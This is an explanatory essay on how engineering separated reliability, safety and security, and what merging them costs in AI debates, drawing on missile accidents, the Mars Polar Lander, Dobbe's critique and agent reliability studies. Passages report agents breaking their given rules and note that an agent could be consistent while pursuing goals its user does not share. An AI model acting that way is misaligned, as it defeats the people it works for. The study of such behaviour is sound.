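# Safety, security and reliability: how engineering separated them and what merging them costs in AI

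## How engineering came to treat reliability, safety and security as separate

Reliability, safety and security are three properties that engineers try to build into machines, software and the organisations that run them. Reliability is the probability that a system or part performs its specified function for a given time under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm or loss caused by a system. Security is the protection of a system and its contents against deliberate attack or misuse. During the twentieth century, each property acquired its own engineering discipline, with its own methods, textbooks and careers. Whether safety includes deliberate harm is still disputed. The engineers who founded the safety discipline mostly had accidents in mind.

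Writers and policymakers who deal with artificial intelligence (AI) often use one word, usually "safety", for reliability, safety and security. Whether they lose anything by this depends on what engineers in each discipline learned separately, and on why the disciplines separated. Much of this separation happened between about 1945 and 1975, in and around the United States military.

### Reliability becomes a statistic

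*Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* (Saleh and Marais, 2006) traces the word "reliability" to Samuel Taylor Coleridge in 1816. Engineers gave it a technical meaning just after the First World War, when they wanted to compare aeroplanes with one, two and four engines. They measured it in accidents per hour of flight, according to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994). A modern engineer would call that a measure of safety. The difference hardly arose for those aircraft, because a second engine was there in case the first stopped, and an engine stopping in mid-air was both a breakdown and a danger.

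Complicated equipment separated reliability from safety, because it could fail often without hurting anybody. The German team that developed the V-1 missile during the Second World War saw its first ten fail, some on the launching pad and others by falling early into the English Channel, despite careful work and efforts to get high-quality parts. The team called in a mathematician, Robert Lusser, who explained the failures by showing that if a system needs every one of its parts, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. A device with 100 parts, each 99 percent reliable, is only about 37 percent reliable.

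American forces had the same trouble on a larger scale. Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer (1956) collected the figures in *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment*, a design manual prepared for the Air Force. In 1949 about 70 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not operating properly. The Navy was supplying a million replacement parts a year to keep 160,000 pieces of equipment running. Radar was malfunctioning 84 percent of the time, and the Air Force could barely get 20 trouble-free hours from its bombers' electronics. Vacuum tubes, the glass valves that did the work transistors do now, caused the most trouble. Technicians replaced five tubes for every one component of any other kind.

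By 1950 the military had realised that it was spending more to maintain its electronics than to design and build them. The Department of Defense set up an ad hoc group that December, and in August 1952 a permanent one, the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, or AGREE. Its remit covered equipment from conception to maintenance in the field. According to LIMSWiki's *Reliability engineering*, its recommendations included better components and requirements for quality and reliability. Saleh and Marais credit the group's 1957 report with helping to found reliability engineering, a new discipline that drew together a decade of scattered efforts.

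Engineers first had to decide how to measure reliability. Henney and colleagues describe five possible measures: the average time between failures, the number of failures per year, the hours of maintenance needed per hour of operation, the share of time that equipment is ready for use, and the share of missions not interrupted by a failure. A repair depot and a bomber crew would choose different ones. The standard definition became a probability, which engineers can calculate with a very short formula for many kinds of equipment.

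Suppose that a working device is equally likely to fail in the next hour whatever its age, and write λ (lambda) for its failure rate per hour. In a short interval dt, a fraction λ·dt of the surviving devices fails, so the surviving fraction R falls according to dR/dt = −λR. The solution is

R(t) = exp(−λt),

which is the probability that a device is still working after t hours. The mean life is 1/λ. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, presents this as the simplest of all lifetime models, since λ is the only thing anyone has to estimate.

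If we treat the bomber electronics' 20 hours as the mean time between failures, λ is 1/20, or 0.05 failures an hour. The chance of completing an eight-hour mission without a failure is exp(−0.05 × 8) = exp(−0.4), about 67 percent, so about one mission in three has a failure. The chance of reaching the full 20 hours is exp(−1), or 37 percent, so the equipment usually fails before reaching its mean life. To survive eight hours 95 percent of the time, it would need a mean life of about 156 hours. Lusser's rule also becomes simpler here. Because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, the failure rate of the whole is the sum of the failure rates of its parts.

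The assumption of a constant failure rate is often wrong early and late in a component's life. Tubes failed most in their first 50 to 100 hours, and anything with a cathode that wears out fails more as it ages. Between those stages, though, the formula could guide maintenance. Some crews replaced every tube in a set after a fixed period, such as 1,000 hours. If the chance of failure does not depend on age, this wastes working tubes and may cause more failures, because new tubes still have their riskiest hours ahead. Studies of discarded tubes found that about a third were still within their electrical limits.

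The military also wrote reliability figures into contracts. *Handbook for Reliability and Maintainability Monitors* (Allen, Barton and colleagues, 1964) advised the Air Force officers who supervised suppliers. Its table let buyer and seller each put a figure on the risk of a wrong decision. Suppose a contract requires a mean of 100 hours between failures, and the Air Force tests a set for 100 hours and rejects it if it fails once. Equipment that exactly meets the contract passes only 37 percent of the time, and a supplier who wants to pass 90 percent of the time must deliver equipment with ten times the required mean. If the test allows one failure, equipment with twice the required mean passes about 90 percent of the time, but equipment with a quarter of the required mean still passes about 10 percent of the time.

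All of this depends on counting failures, and λ counts every failure equally, whatever its consequences. A radio that goes dead on the ground adds as much to the total as one that goes dead in a storm.

### Missiles and system safety

Crashes were a separate problem for the Air Force, which lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, with 8,547 people killed. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, writes that pilots received most of the blame. Many flight engineers in industry thought that was too simple, and argued that designers should build safety into an aircraft as they did performance and structural strength. The phrase "system safety" may have first appeared in a 1954 seminar paper by C. O. Miller, a pioneer of aviation safety.

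Missile accidents settled the argument, because they could not be blamed on pilots. The Atlas F was an intercontinental ballistic missile that crews kept in an underground silo and raised to the surface on a lift. Four of the 71 missiles blew up in their silos during operational testing within eighteen months of the fleet becoming operational. In one case, the designers had planned the lift's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile, but had not considered that after an exercise the crew would have to lower it, still full of fuel, to drain it. The lift's drive failed in the last five feet of the descent, and the explosion widened the silo from 40 feet across to about 100.

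Investigators traced a large percentage of early aerospace losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management. At one silo, the safety engineer advised against continuing a test because the oxygen concentration was too high, but those in charge went ahead and a fire destroyed the missile. Elsewhere, a single-point failure in a hydraulic system caused a 120-ton door to fall, killing five people. Other launches failed because gyroscopes or electrical plugs were installed the wrong way round, or because managers under schedule pressure ignored signs of trouble.

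In *An Introduction to System Safety*, an article for NASA's magazine, Leveson explains that each designer, manager and engineer on the first missile projects was responsible for the reliability of his own component or subsystem. Nobody had the job of looking for problems between components, so they went unnoticed until something exploded.

The discipline that grew out of this, system safety, treats safety as a property of the whole system, including people and organisations. Its basic unit is the hazard, a state of the system that leads to a loss when combined with bad conditions around it. The high oxygen level in the silo was a hazard because it harmed no one by itself, but with a spark the missile would burn. An engineer cannot promise that there will never be a spark, but can design the silo so that oxygen does not build up, or so that nobody can proceed with a test when it does. Reliability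 engineers start from parts and ask how often they fail, while system safety engineers start from the loss and ask what states could lead to it, whether or not a part has failed. Leveson has long argued that confusing the two approaches leads to deaths.

The older approach in aviation, called fly-fix-fly, was to investigate a crash, remove its cause, and write the remedy into the standards. This prevents the same accident from happening twice, but the Department of Defense concluded that waiting for the first one was unacceptable with nuclear weapons. Fixing the Atlas F would also have cost so much that the department retired the whole weapon system and brought forward its successor, the Minuteman.

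Minuteman was the first weapon system with a formal safety programme in its contract. The Air Force had published the first military specification for system safety in 1962. A 1966 directive extended such programmes to all Defense Department development and modification contracts, and the first system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, followed in June 1969. Engineers on Minuteman and similar programmes developed the fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could produce it. NASA took up system safety after a fire at Cape Kennedy killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Until then its safety effort had concentrated on protecting industrial workers.

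Safety engineering never fully separated from reliability engineering. Makers of commercial aircraft still assure safety by tracing each hazard to particular components and setting a reliability target for each, and nuclear engineers rely heavily on redundant equipment. According to Leveson, this is because these industries change their designs slowly, so past failures remain a good guide to future ones. Missile designers in 1960 had no comparable record of past failures to guide them.

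### Time-sharing and the malicious user

Computer security began as a problem of sharing. Early military computers usually ran one job at a time, so their owners could protect secret data by locking the room and removing the tapes between jobs. Time-sharing changed this in the 1960s by letting many people use one machine at once, often from distant terminals. Some of them had clearance for secrets that others were not supposed to see.

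In October 1967 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency organised a task force on computer security under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) dates the first software reliability model to the same year. Some engineers therefore began to estimate how often programs would fail by themselves at about the same time as others began to ask what a person could make them do.

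The task force's report, Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, separates accidental disclosure, in which a fault or a careless operator exposes information, from deliberate penetration. A penetrator may want to obtain information from the system, to make the system work to his own advantage, or to leave it unreliable or unusable for its legitimate operator. These aims correspond closely to the three properties that security engineers now say they protect. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read what the system holds. Integrity means that nobody without permission can alter its data or its behaviour. Availability means that people with permission can use it when they need it. (Computer scientists later put availability and integrity together with reliability and safety under the heading of dependability.)

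"Vulnerability" now usually means a weakness that an adversary can exploit. Ware used the word more loosely, to include accidental leaks, but his examples of deliberate entry fit the later sense. Programmers often left a hidden way into a system, called a trap door, so that they could make changes during development, and meant to close it before the system went into service. If access codes had four digits, a user could try any four and see what they opened.

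Ware also saw that a malfunction might matter to one discipline and not to another. A software fault that damaged one user's files might be a serious reliability problem but pose no security risk. Another fault might pass one user's data to someone else. An attacker might also learn to cause malfunctions deliberately, so that the attack looked like an ordinary fault.

Two years later an Air Force panel made this person its main concern. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) called him the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take control of the machine. Commercial systems had almost no defence against him. Anderson wrote that their designers had assumed a benign environment, in which any apparent violation was an accident, and so had designed controls to contain accidents and errors. The Air Force could avoid the problem by clearing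 every user to the highest level or by running separate machines, but both were expensive. The panel thought sharing machines securely might save 20 to 40 percent of the cost of computers that handled classified data.

The general term for a malicious user is an adversary, someone who chooses actions to make a system fail or do harm and who adapts to its defences. Adversaries make test results harder to interpret. Anderson discussed "tiger teams", groups of specialists who tested systems by trying to break into them, and remarked that no known team had yet failed. He argued that even if one did, the result would show only that the system's security was unknown, because so much depended on the team's skill. In the Air Force's radar test, 100 hours without a fault would support a numerical prediction about the next 100 if faults arrive at random, but no such prediction follows from a week in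 which a tiger team finds nothing.

The young disciplines agreed that their concerns had to be addressed during design. Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist, told a 1968 NATO conference on software that nobody could establish a program's quality after the fact, because it depended on how the designers had structured the program. Advocates of system safety wanted hazards dealt with before the final design decisions. Anderson's panel saw little chance of securing a system by adding to it later. This coincidence later encouraged people who wanted to bring the fields back together.

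At the time, people in these fields had little reason to meet. In a 2000 message about *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, Ware credited the report with launching computer security inside the Defense Department and eventually elsewhere. He was judging the work of a committee he had chaired, but the report did come early and named most of the problems.

### Two professions

Factories, airports and power stations also need physical security, such as guards, fences and locks. According to *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (Bieder and Pettersen Gould, 2020), civilian industry dealt with security mainly where it touched national defence for most of the Cold War. The attacks of 11 September 2001 expanded this work. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration that November, and European countries made similar changes. Managers of hazardous plants, who had decades of practice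 in preventing accidents, now had to plan for people who wanted to cause a disaster. Many organisations are still unsure whether to handle safety and security in one department or two.

Even within one airport, security screeners and safety staff have different training, use different technology and work under different regulations, and sometimes under different contracts. La Porte, whose chapter in the same book draws on years of observing hazardous organisations, expects safety measures to be used often and at low intensity, and security measures rarely but with great intensity. A safety department can therefore learn from frequent small incidents, while a security department may go years without a serious attack and cannot easily tell whether its precautions worked or nobody tried to attack.

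The fields also differ on disclosure. Reliability and safety engineers improve their work by sharing reports of failures. In the early 1950s one military programme collected tens of thousands of discarded tubes, recorded what was known about each on punched cards, and sent many back to their manufacturers for study. The Air Force later printed its accounts of the Atlas explosions in a handbook for managers. Telling other designers about a weak hydraulic door can only help them, because describing the fault doesn't make the door more likely to fail. But describing a weak access control can help an attacker get past it. Security researchers may therefore have to keep results confidential where safety researchers aim for openness.

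Ware's report is an early example of this caution and its drawbacks. In the original edition, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), the task force acknowledged that everything in the text could be found in a well-stocked technical library. The government still classified it as Confidential because it expected readers to take it for official policy. The report stayed classified until 1975, and most of industry and the civil agencies had no access to it until RAND reissued it in 1979.

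The most direct attempt to measure how much the professions differ is a chapter by Brooks and Coole (2020), *Divergence of Safety and Security*. They used earlier studies to compare what practitioners are expected to know in occupational health and safety with what they are expected to know in corporate security. One of the security studies drew on 104 university courses in four countries. The two lists of knowledge overlap in their headings. Practitioners in both occupations assess risks, choose controls and use the same international standard for risk management, ISO 31000.

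The content under the headings differs. Safety practitioners look for hazards and study accidents and damage to health, while security practitioners look for threats, by which Brooks and Coole mean an adversary's intent and capability, and study crime. Safety controls deal largely with human error and compliance, while security controls are meant to deter or delay intruders, detect those who get in, and send someone in response. Australian law also treats the occupations differently. Employers must take advice on health and safety from a suitably qualified person, but there is no comparable professional requirement for security beyond a police licence in parts of the industry. Brooks and Coole conclude that the professions are distinct and will grow further apart, and that merging them would only blur each profession's knowledge.

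The comparison is good evidence that the training differs, but weaker evidence about whether the subjects themselves do. Two fields that started in different offices, for different employers, would have different syllabuses even if their subject matter were the same. Brooks and Coole also say that both occupations are still striving for professional standing, which gives each a motive to stress what is special about it. And a workplace safety officer's job differs from a missile engineer's, as a corporate security manager's does from the work of Anderson's panel. Still, anyone who puts the two jobs under one title will be hiring people who have learned to look for different things.

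### One lift, one property at a time

A passenger lift can be reliable, safe or secure without being either of the other two. Suppose a lift in an old office block has run every day for twenty years. It is reliable, but it is unsafe because its doors have no sensor and close hard on anyone slow, and it is insecure because anyone can walk in from the street and ride it to the floor where the company keeps its personnel files.

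The owner replaces it with a very cautiously designed model. It stops whenever a sensor gives an odd reading, its brake always holds, and its doors reopen if they touch even a sleeve. It hurts no one, but it is out of order two days a week, and anyone can still use the button for the fourth floor.

The owners of a neighbouring building have spent their money on card readers that stop people reaching a floor without permission, a locked motor room and a controller that outsiders cannot tamper with. But the machinery is worn out, so the lift breaks down constantly. On some days it stops well below the landing with the doors open, and passengers fall as they step out.

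The cautious lift is safe in the sense that concerned the missile engineers, who were trying to prevent accidents. Suppose a stranger enters its unlocked motor room and releases the brake. By the engineers' narrower definition, the lift was safe all along but lacked security, though anyone who counts deliberate harm under safety will say it was never safe.

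## The view that safety is not reliability

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson argues that a system can be reliable without being safe, or safe without being reliable, and that improving one property sometimes damages the other. She rejects the assumption, held by many engineers, that a system will have no accidents if nothing in it fails.

Her argument depends on what engineers mean by failure. A part fails when it does not meet its requirements under the conditions they cover. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody required them to stop a car in so short a distance. A part's reliability therefore depends on its specification. An accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss, which can happen even if every part meets its specification.

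For a long time the difference had little practical importance. Designers of electromechanical machines could anticipate most of the ways the parts would affect each other, and test a machine thoroughly enough to remove design errors before anyone used it. Most of the remaining accidents happened because parts broke. Better parts and spare parts prevented many of those, so reliability was a fair proxy for safety.

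Leveson argues that software lets engineers build systems with more interactions than they can foresee or test. Every part of such a system may meet its own requirements while the parts together cause a loss, which she calls a component interaction accident. Spare parts do little to prevent these accidents. They help with breakdowns, which are roughly random, because a spare will probably still work when the original breaks. But a spare with the same design error as the original will repeat the error.

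A system with unreliable parts can also be safe, if its designers ensure that a broken part leaves it in a harmless state. Operators who ignore a procedure are unreliable by definition, but some have prevented accidents by doing so when the procedure did not suit the circumstances. Leveson cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as a case in which operators did harm by following their training.

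A system can be reliable as a whole and still be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that produces its chemicals very reliably but also releases poison into the surroundings. The plant's mission is to make chemicals, and not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how it does so. Measuring how reliably the plant achieves its mission doesn't show whether it meets the constraint. Some constraints even work against the mission. For example, the best protections against a nuclear weapon going off by accident also make it less likely to go off when its owners want it to.

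### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that disappeared on 3 December 1999 while landing near the planet's south pole. It sent no data during the descent, so a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, had to reconstruct the loss from design documents and ground tests. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board could not rule out other causes but had little doubt that the engines had shut down too early.

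Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the designers let any one leg trigger the shutdown. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown if two readings in a row were positive. But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and in most tests this movement made the sensors give a brief false signal. A false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two positive readings.

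The software did not act on the sensors until the radar detected that the ground was 40 metres away. It then checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. None was, because the false signals had ended about a minute earlier, but the record of a touchdown was still in memory. The software therefore shut off the engines, and the lander fell the rest of the way, hitting the ground at about 22 metres a second. The planned speed was 2.4 metres a second (Casani, 2000, *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*). One extra line of code to clear the old record would have prevented the early shutdown. The engineers working on the next lander, planned for 2001, found the fault during a test when one of them pressed a "touchdown" button too early and let go, but the engines stopped anyway.

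Leveson writes that no part failed, because the legs and the software both did what their requirements specified, but the investigation complicates this. According to JPL, the system requirements barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, to guard against false signals. Whoever transferred the requirements to the software specification left that rule out. The software met the specification its programmers had but not the system's requirements, and Casani, who had chaired the review board, told Congress that it was "not properly implemented".

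Since Leveson defines failure relative to requirements, either verdict is defensible. Her argument requires only that better parts would not have saved the lander, which seems true. A spare computer running the same code would have stopped the engines at the same moment. The problem was a lack of communication between teams. A test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the software review two weeks later.

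System safety methods did not save the lander either. After NASA lost a sister spacecraft in September 1999, JPL had more than 50 senior experts build a fault tree for the landing. The tree included a false touchdown signal, but the contractor's description of the software reassured the experts, and they moved on.

An earlier accident at a chemical reactor in England supports the argument more clearly. Leveson describes a computer that controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. When it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it did as programmed. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.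 Leveson remarks that if engineers had foreseen this sequence, they would have changed the design to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, without bothering to calculate the sequence's probability. Her method for finding such sequences in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is used to identify which control actions would be unsafe and why they might occur.

### When safety costs reliability

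Suppose a gas pipe has a valve that closes when a detector finds a leak. The valve fails to close 1 percent of the time when it should. It also has a 1 percent chance each month of closing for no reason.

An engineer who is worried about explosions fits a second, identical valve further along the same pipe. Gas now keeps flowing in an emergency only if both valves fail to close. If their failures are independent, the chance of this is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent, a hundred times lower than with one valve. But either valve can cut off the supply by closing needlessly, and the chance that at least one does so in a given month is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or about 2 percent, so the heating goes off about twice as often. If the engineer had instead put the valves on parallel branches, so that gas could flow through either, the chance of a needless interruption in a given month would fall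 to 0.01 percent, but gas would keep flowing in about 2 percent of emergencies.

A reliability engineer could fairly object that the second valve did increase reliability, if the function we care about is stopping the gas in an emergency. That function now works 99.99 percent of the time, up from 99 percent. On this view, safety is just the reliability of protective functions, and the example only shows that a valve has two functions. I think we should accept this for the valve, because we know the danger and can specify what must not happen. The reactor's programmers did not know the danger, and the computer perfectly followed the specification they had. Leveson's argument therefore matters most for hazards that nobody has specified yet.

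Which outcome is safe also depends on the surroundings. If the pipe carries oxygen to a hospital ward, closing it needlessly is the hazard.

The lander had a similar arrangement. Any one of its three legs could stop the engines, so it could tolerate a dead sensor, but a single false signal was enough to destroy it. Requiring two legs to agree would have delayed the shutdown on uneven ground. During the investigation, engineers twice unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander in a chamber that reproduced Martian temperatures. A two-leg rule would have prevented the crash in the first test, when only one leg gave a false signal that would have stopped the engines, but not in the second, when two did. The same movement shook all three sensors, so their errors were not independent.

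Adding spares is only one way to make a system safer. *Beyond Normal Accidents* recommends simpler designs, such as colour-coded connectors that fit together in only one way, which reduce wiring errors. These connectors might have prevented the early missile failures in which someone had reversed an electrical plug, and they do not involve the trade-off between the two valves.

### Dobbe's application to AI

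Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has done the most to bring this argument into debates about AI. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons from Leveson's book. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. He complains that research on AI safety concentrates on the model, meaning its data, parameters and the mathematical objective it optimises, and neglects how people use it.

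Dobbe's example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Developers may adjust the model until its outputs pass a statistical test of fairness. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, officers using the software will still make more arrests there. If the developers then retrain the model on those arrests, they strengthen the bias. Dobbe concludes that designers should draw the system's boundary widely enough to include the police practices that produce the data.

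This is a good argument for a wider boundary, but the model may not have been reliable. If it was meant to predict crime but predicted police activity, it performed badly. It was reliable only if its specification was to forecast recorded arrests, and in that case the specification was wrong, as at the English reactor.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes the same criticism of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in which 96 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, survey the risks of general-purpose AI. Dobbe thinks the report mistakes the reliability of a model's outputs for safety. He argues that a model's reliability can be measured by testing the model alone, but its safety depends on the people and institutions around it. A very accurate facial recognition system can do great harm if its owners use it to persecute a minority. An AI weather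 forecast can be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots have up-to-date measurements and are trained to respond to sudden changes.

Dobbe cites as evidence the report's conclusion that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe behaviour by models. This is weak evidence, because "reliably" here describes how well the safeguards work. Someone can say that a fire door does not reliably stop fires without confusing fire safety with the reliability of doors.

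The glossary supports him better. It defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", which directs attention to what the model produces. It also defines a system as one or more models plus components such as user interfaces and content filters, and so leaves out the people using it. But its examples of unsafe systems include systems that people use for "nefarious purposes", so it already covers the persecutors with their facial recognition. (In the narrower sense of safety, which covers only accidents, they would be a problem of misuse.)

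The report's list of risks also counts against Dobbe's reading. It lists reliability problems alongside bias and loss of control as kinds of malfunction, and it has separate categories for malicious use and for systemic risks such as effects on employment. This arrangement is hardly consistent with treating safety and reliability as the same thing. The report even defines system safety much as Leveson does, including management, organisational structures and human factors, although Dobbe points out that the executive summary and recommendations omit the idea.

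The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report still treats reliability as one topic under malfunctions, with examples such as models that fabricate information. Its recommendations also extend well beyond the model. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* says they include strengthening critical infrastructure and helping institutions respond to new threats. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed "system safety assessment" as a research priority separate from evaluating AI systems. Dobbe's criticism therefore fits the 2025 definitions and their emphasis on technical fixes, but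 not the way either edition classifies risks.

### A broader kind of reliability

Leveson mostly criticises a narrow kind of reliability, which counts every failure equally. Engineers in dangerous industries have sometimes used a broader kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but tolerates more frequent minor failures. If a measure of reliability accounts for how bad failures are and how a system behaves when conditions change, it might include much of what we want from safety.

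In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to construct such a measure for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a database. They surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other industries, found four recurring concerns, and turned them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Main results |
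|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same | Outcomes varied a lot, even in new models; smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
| Robustness (3) | Whether accuracy holds up when tools break, data formats change or users rephrase a request | Most models coped with broken tools and new formats; many did worse after rephrasing |
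| Predictability (3) | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and distinguishes its successes from its failures | The match improved in recent models; the ability to distinguish improved on only one of two benchmarks |
| Safety (2) | How often an agent breaks the rules it has been given, and how serious the violations are | The newest models broke the rules much less often |

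The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and excluded the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent.

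Their measure of consistent outcomes is far from the traditional definition of reliability. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, it scores (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds three times out of five scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04, and one that succeeds every time scores 1. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, whereas under the traditional definition a device that never works has a reliability of zero. The researchers deliberately designed the measure this way to separate consistency from ability, since users can plan around an agent that always fails at the same tasks.

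Rabanser and colleagues explain that they could not simply use the traditional probability, because calculating it requires knowing what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face, and what conditions it will operate under. An agent may reach the right answer by an unsafe route, and it may encounter websites and instructions that nobody listed in advance. The researchers therefore present their metrics as a working method of measurement and leave the formal definition for later.

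Over the 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on GAIA. Two benchmarks are a narrow sample, and the researchers used only one software framework to run the agents on each, so agents built differently might have done better or worse. They also switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' outputs where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

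The safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1 percent of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks also scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. If "serious" meant leaking customers' data, most companies would much prefer the second agent. The researchers reduce this problem by publishing frequency and severity separately. They also leave safety out of the overall reliability score, because averaging it with the other dimensions could hide rare catastrophes.

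This is the best available reply to Leveson, and it answers part of her argument, because an engineer who uses these metrics will not treat a misspelt file name and a deleted database as equal failures. But the results also support her view that safety is not reliability, since violations fell sharply in the newest models while consistency hardly improved. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

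The safety metrics also depend on someone writing the right rules. The four rules for the airline tasks covered unauthorised changes, incorrect charges or refunds, checks on customers' identity, and attempts to get round company policy. Another language model judged whether the agent had broken them. An agent could obey all four rules when it cancels one passenger's ticket, and the airline's booking system could respond by releasing the seat of a child on the same reservation. To find this hazard, someone would have to examine the agent and the booking system together. The study also measures only how agents cope with ordinary variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attacks.

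### A human and an AI looking for the same hazards

Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, but unacceptable if it works alone. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, goes further and proposes measuring safety as the joint reliability of the human and the AI.

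Radpour was responding to LabSafety Bench, a test of whether AI models can recognise dangers in scientific laboratories. LabSafety Bench had concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy, partly because none exceeded 70 percent accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this would matter only if the model worked alone. If a researcher notices 80 percent of hazards, an assistant notices 70 percent, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of hazards, compared with 20 percent for the researcher alone. For a tired researcher on a night shift who notices only half of the hazards, the same assistant would reduce the misses from 50 percent to 15 percent.

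These figures depend on the assumption of independence, just as the valves did. Suppose that a human and an AI each miss 10 percent of hazards. The proportion that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(human misses) × P(AI misses, given that the human missed).

If the human's and the AI's mistakes are independent, the AI misses 10 percent of the hazards that the human misses, and the pair misses 1 percent of all hazards. If the AI misses half of the hazards that the human misses, the pair misses 5 percent. If they miss exactly the same hazards, the pair misses 10 percent, the same as the human alone.

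Radpour argues that the mistakes will be mostly independent, because a language model does not get tired or lose concentration. This is plausible for lapses of attention, but less so for gaps in knowledge. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so a danger that chemists have overlooked for years may also be missing from the model's training. Some hazards are also harder for both people and machines to recognise.

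People may also behave differently once they have an assistant. Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to a mistaken AI. In the first laboratory example, a researcher who relied entirely on the assistant would miss 30 percent of hazards, compared with 20 percent when working alone. Researchers could instead ignore the assistant. Radpour regards false alarms as a minor inconvenience compared with missed hazards, but people who receive too many may stop paying attention to the true ones.

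Some evidence suggests that the combination can work. Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent. Because this research measured doctors and software working together, its results already include any shared mistakes. The laboratory figures are calculated from assumed accuracies, and nobody should use them to approve an assistant. A proper test would give people and the AI the same hazards, separately and then together, and count the hazards both missed. Radpour recommends measuring these shared misses and how often people act on the AI's warnings.

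This proposal tests the human and the model together, which brings it closer to what Dobbe wants than a test of the model alone. But it still measures how well they find hazards that the test's designers already know about.

### Where reliability is still a good guide

Reliability remains a good proxy for safety when engineers know the main hazards, most accidents come from parts breaking, and designs change slowly, as in commercial aviation. Even there, Leveson reports that accident rates rose on aircraft that introduced computerised flight controls and electronic cockpit displays, and that pilots began to make different kinds of mistakes. Nuclear engineers have relied on several barriers that work on different physical principles, so that one cause is unlikely to defeat them all. Replacing those devices with software undermines the assumption that the barriers fail independently, which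 is one reason the industry was slow to adopt computers.

It also matters whether a system can stop safely. A nuclear reactor can usually shut down when something goes wrong, so a reactor that shuts down too often may be expensive without being dangerous. An airliner over the ocean cannot stop, so everyone on board depends on the engines to keep running.

Some uses of AI resemble the airliner in this respect. If a hospital relies on a program to detect dangerous combinations of drugs, a missed combination can directly harm a patient, so the program's miss rate is very informative about its safety. An agent with access to a company's email, files and payments is different, because nobody has a complete list of the ways its actions could combine with the company's other systems to cause harm. Its success rate on test tasks helps in deciding how much work to give it, but is much less informative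 about the damage it could do.

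## The view that security differs from safety because it has an adversary

Leveson's argument with reliability engineers is about losses that no one intends, such as the crash of the Mars Polar Lander and the overheating of the English reactor. Many engineers and computer scientists think the problem changes when someone intends the loss, and that safety and security should therefore remain separate concepts. They use "safety" in its narrow sense, which covers only accidents.

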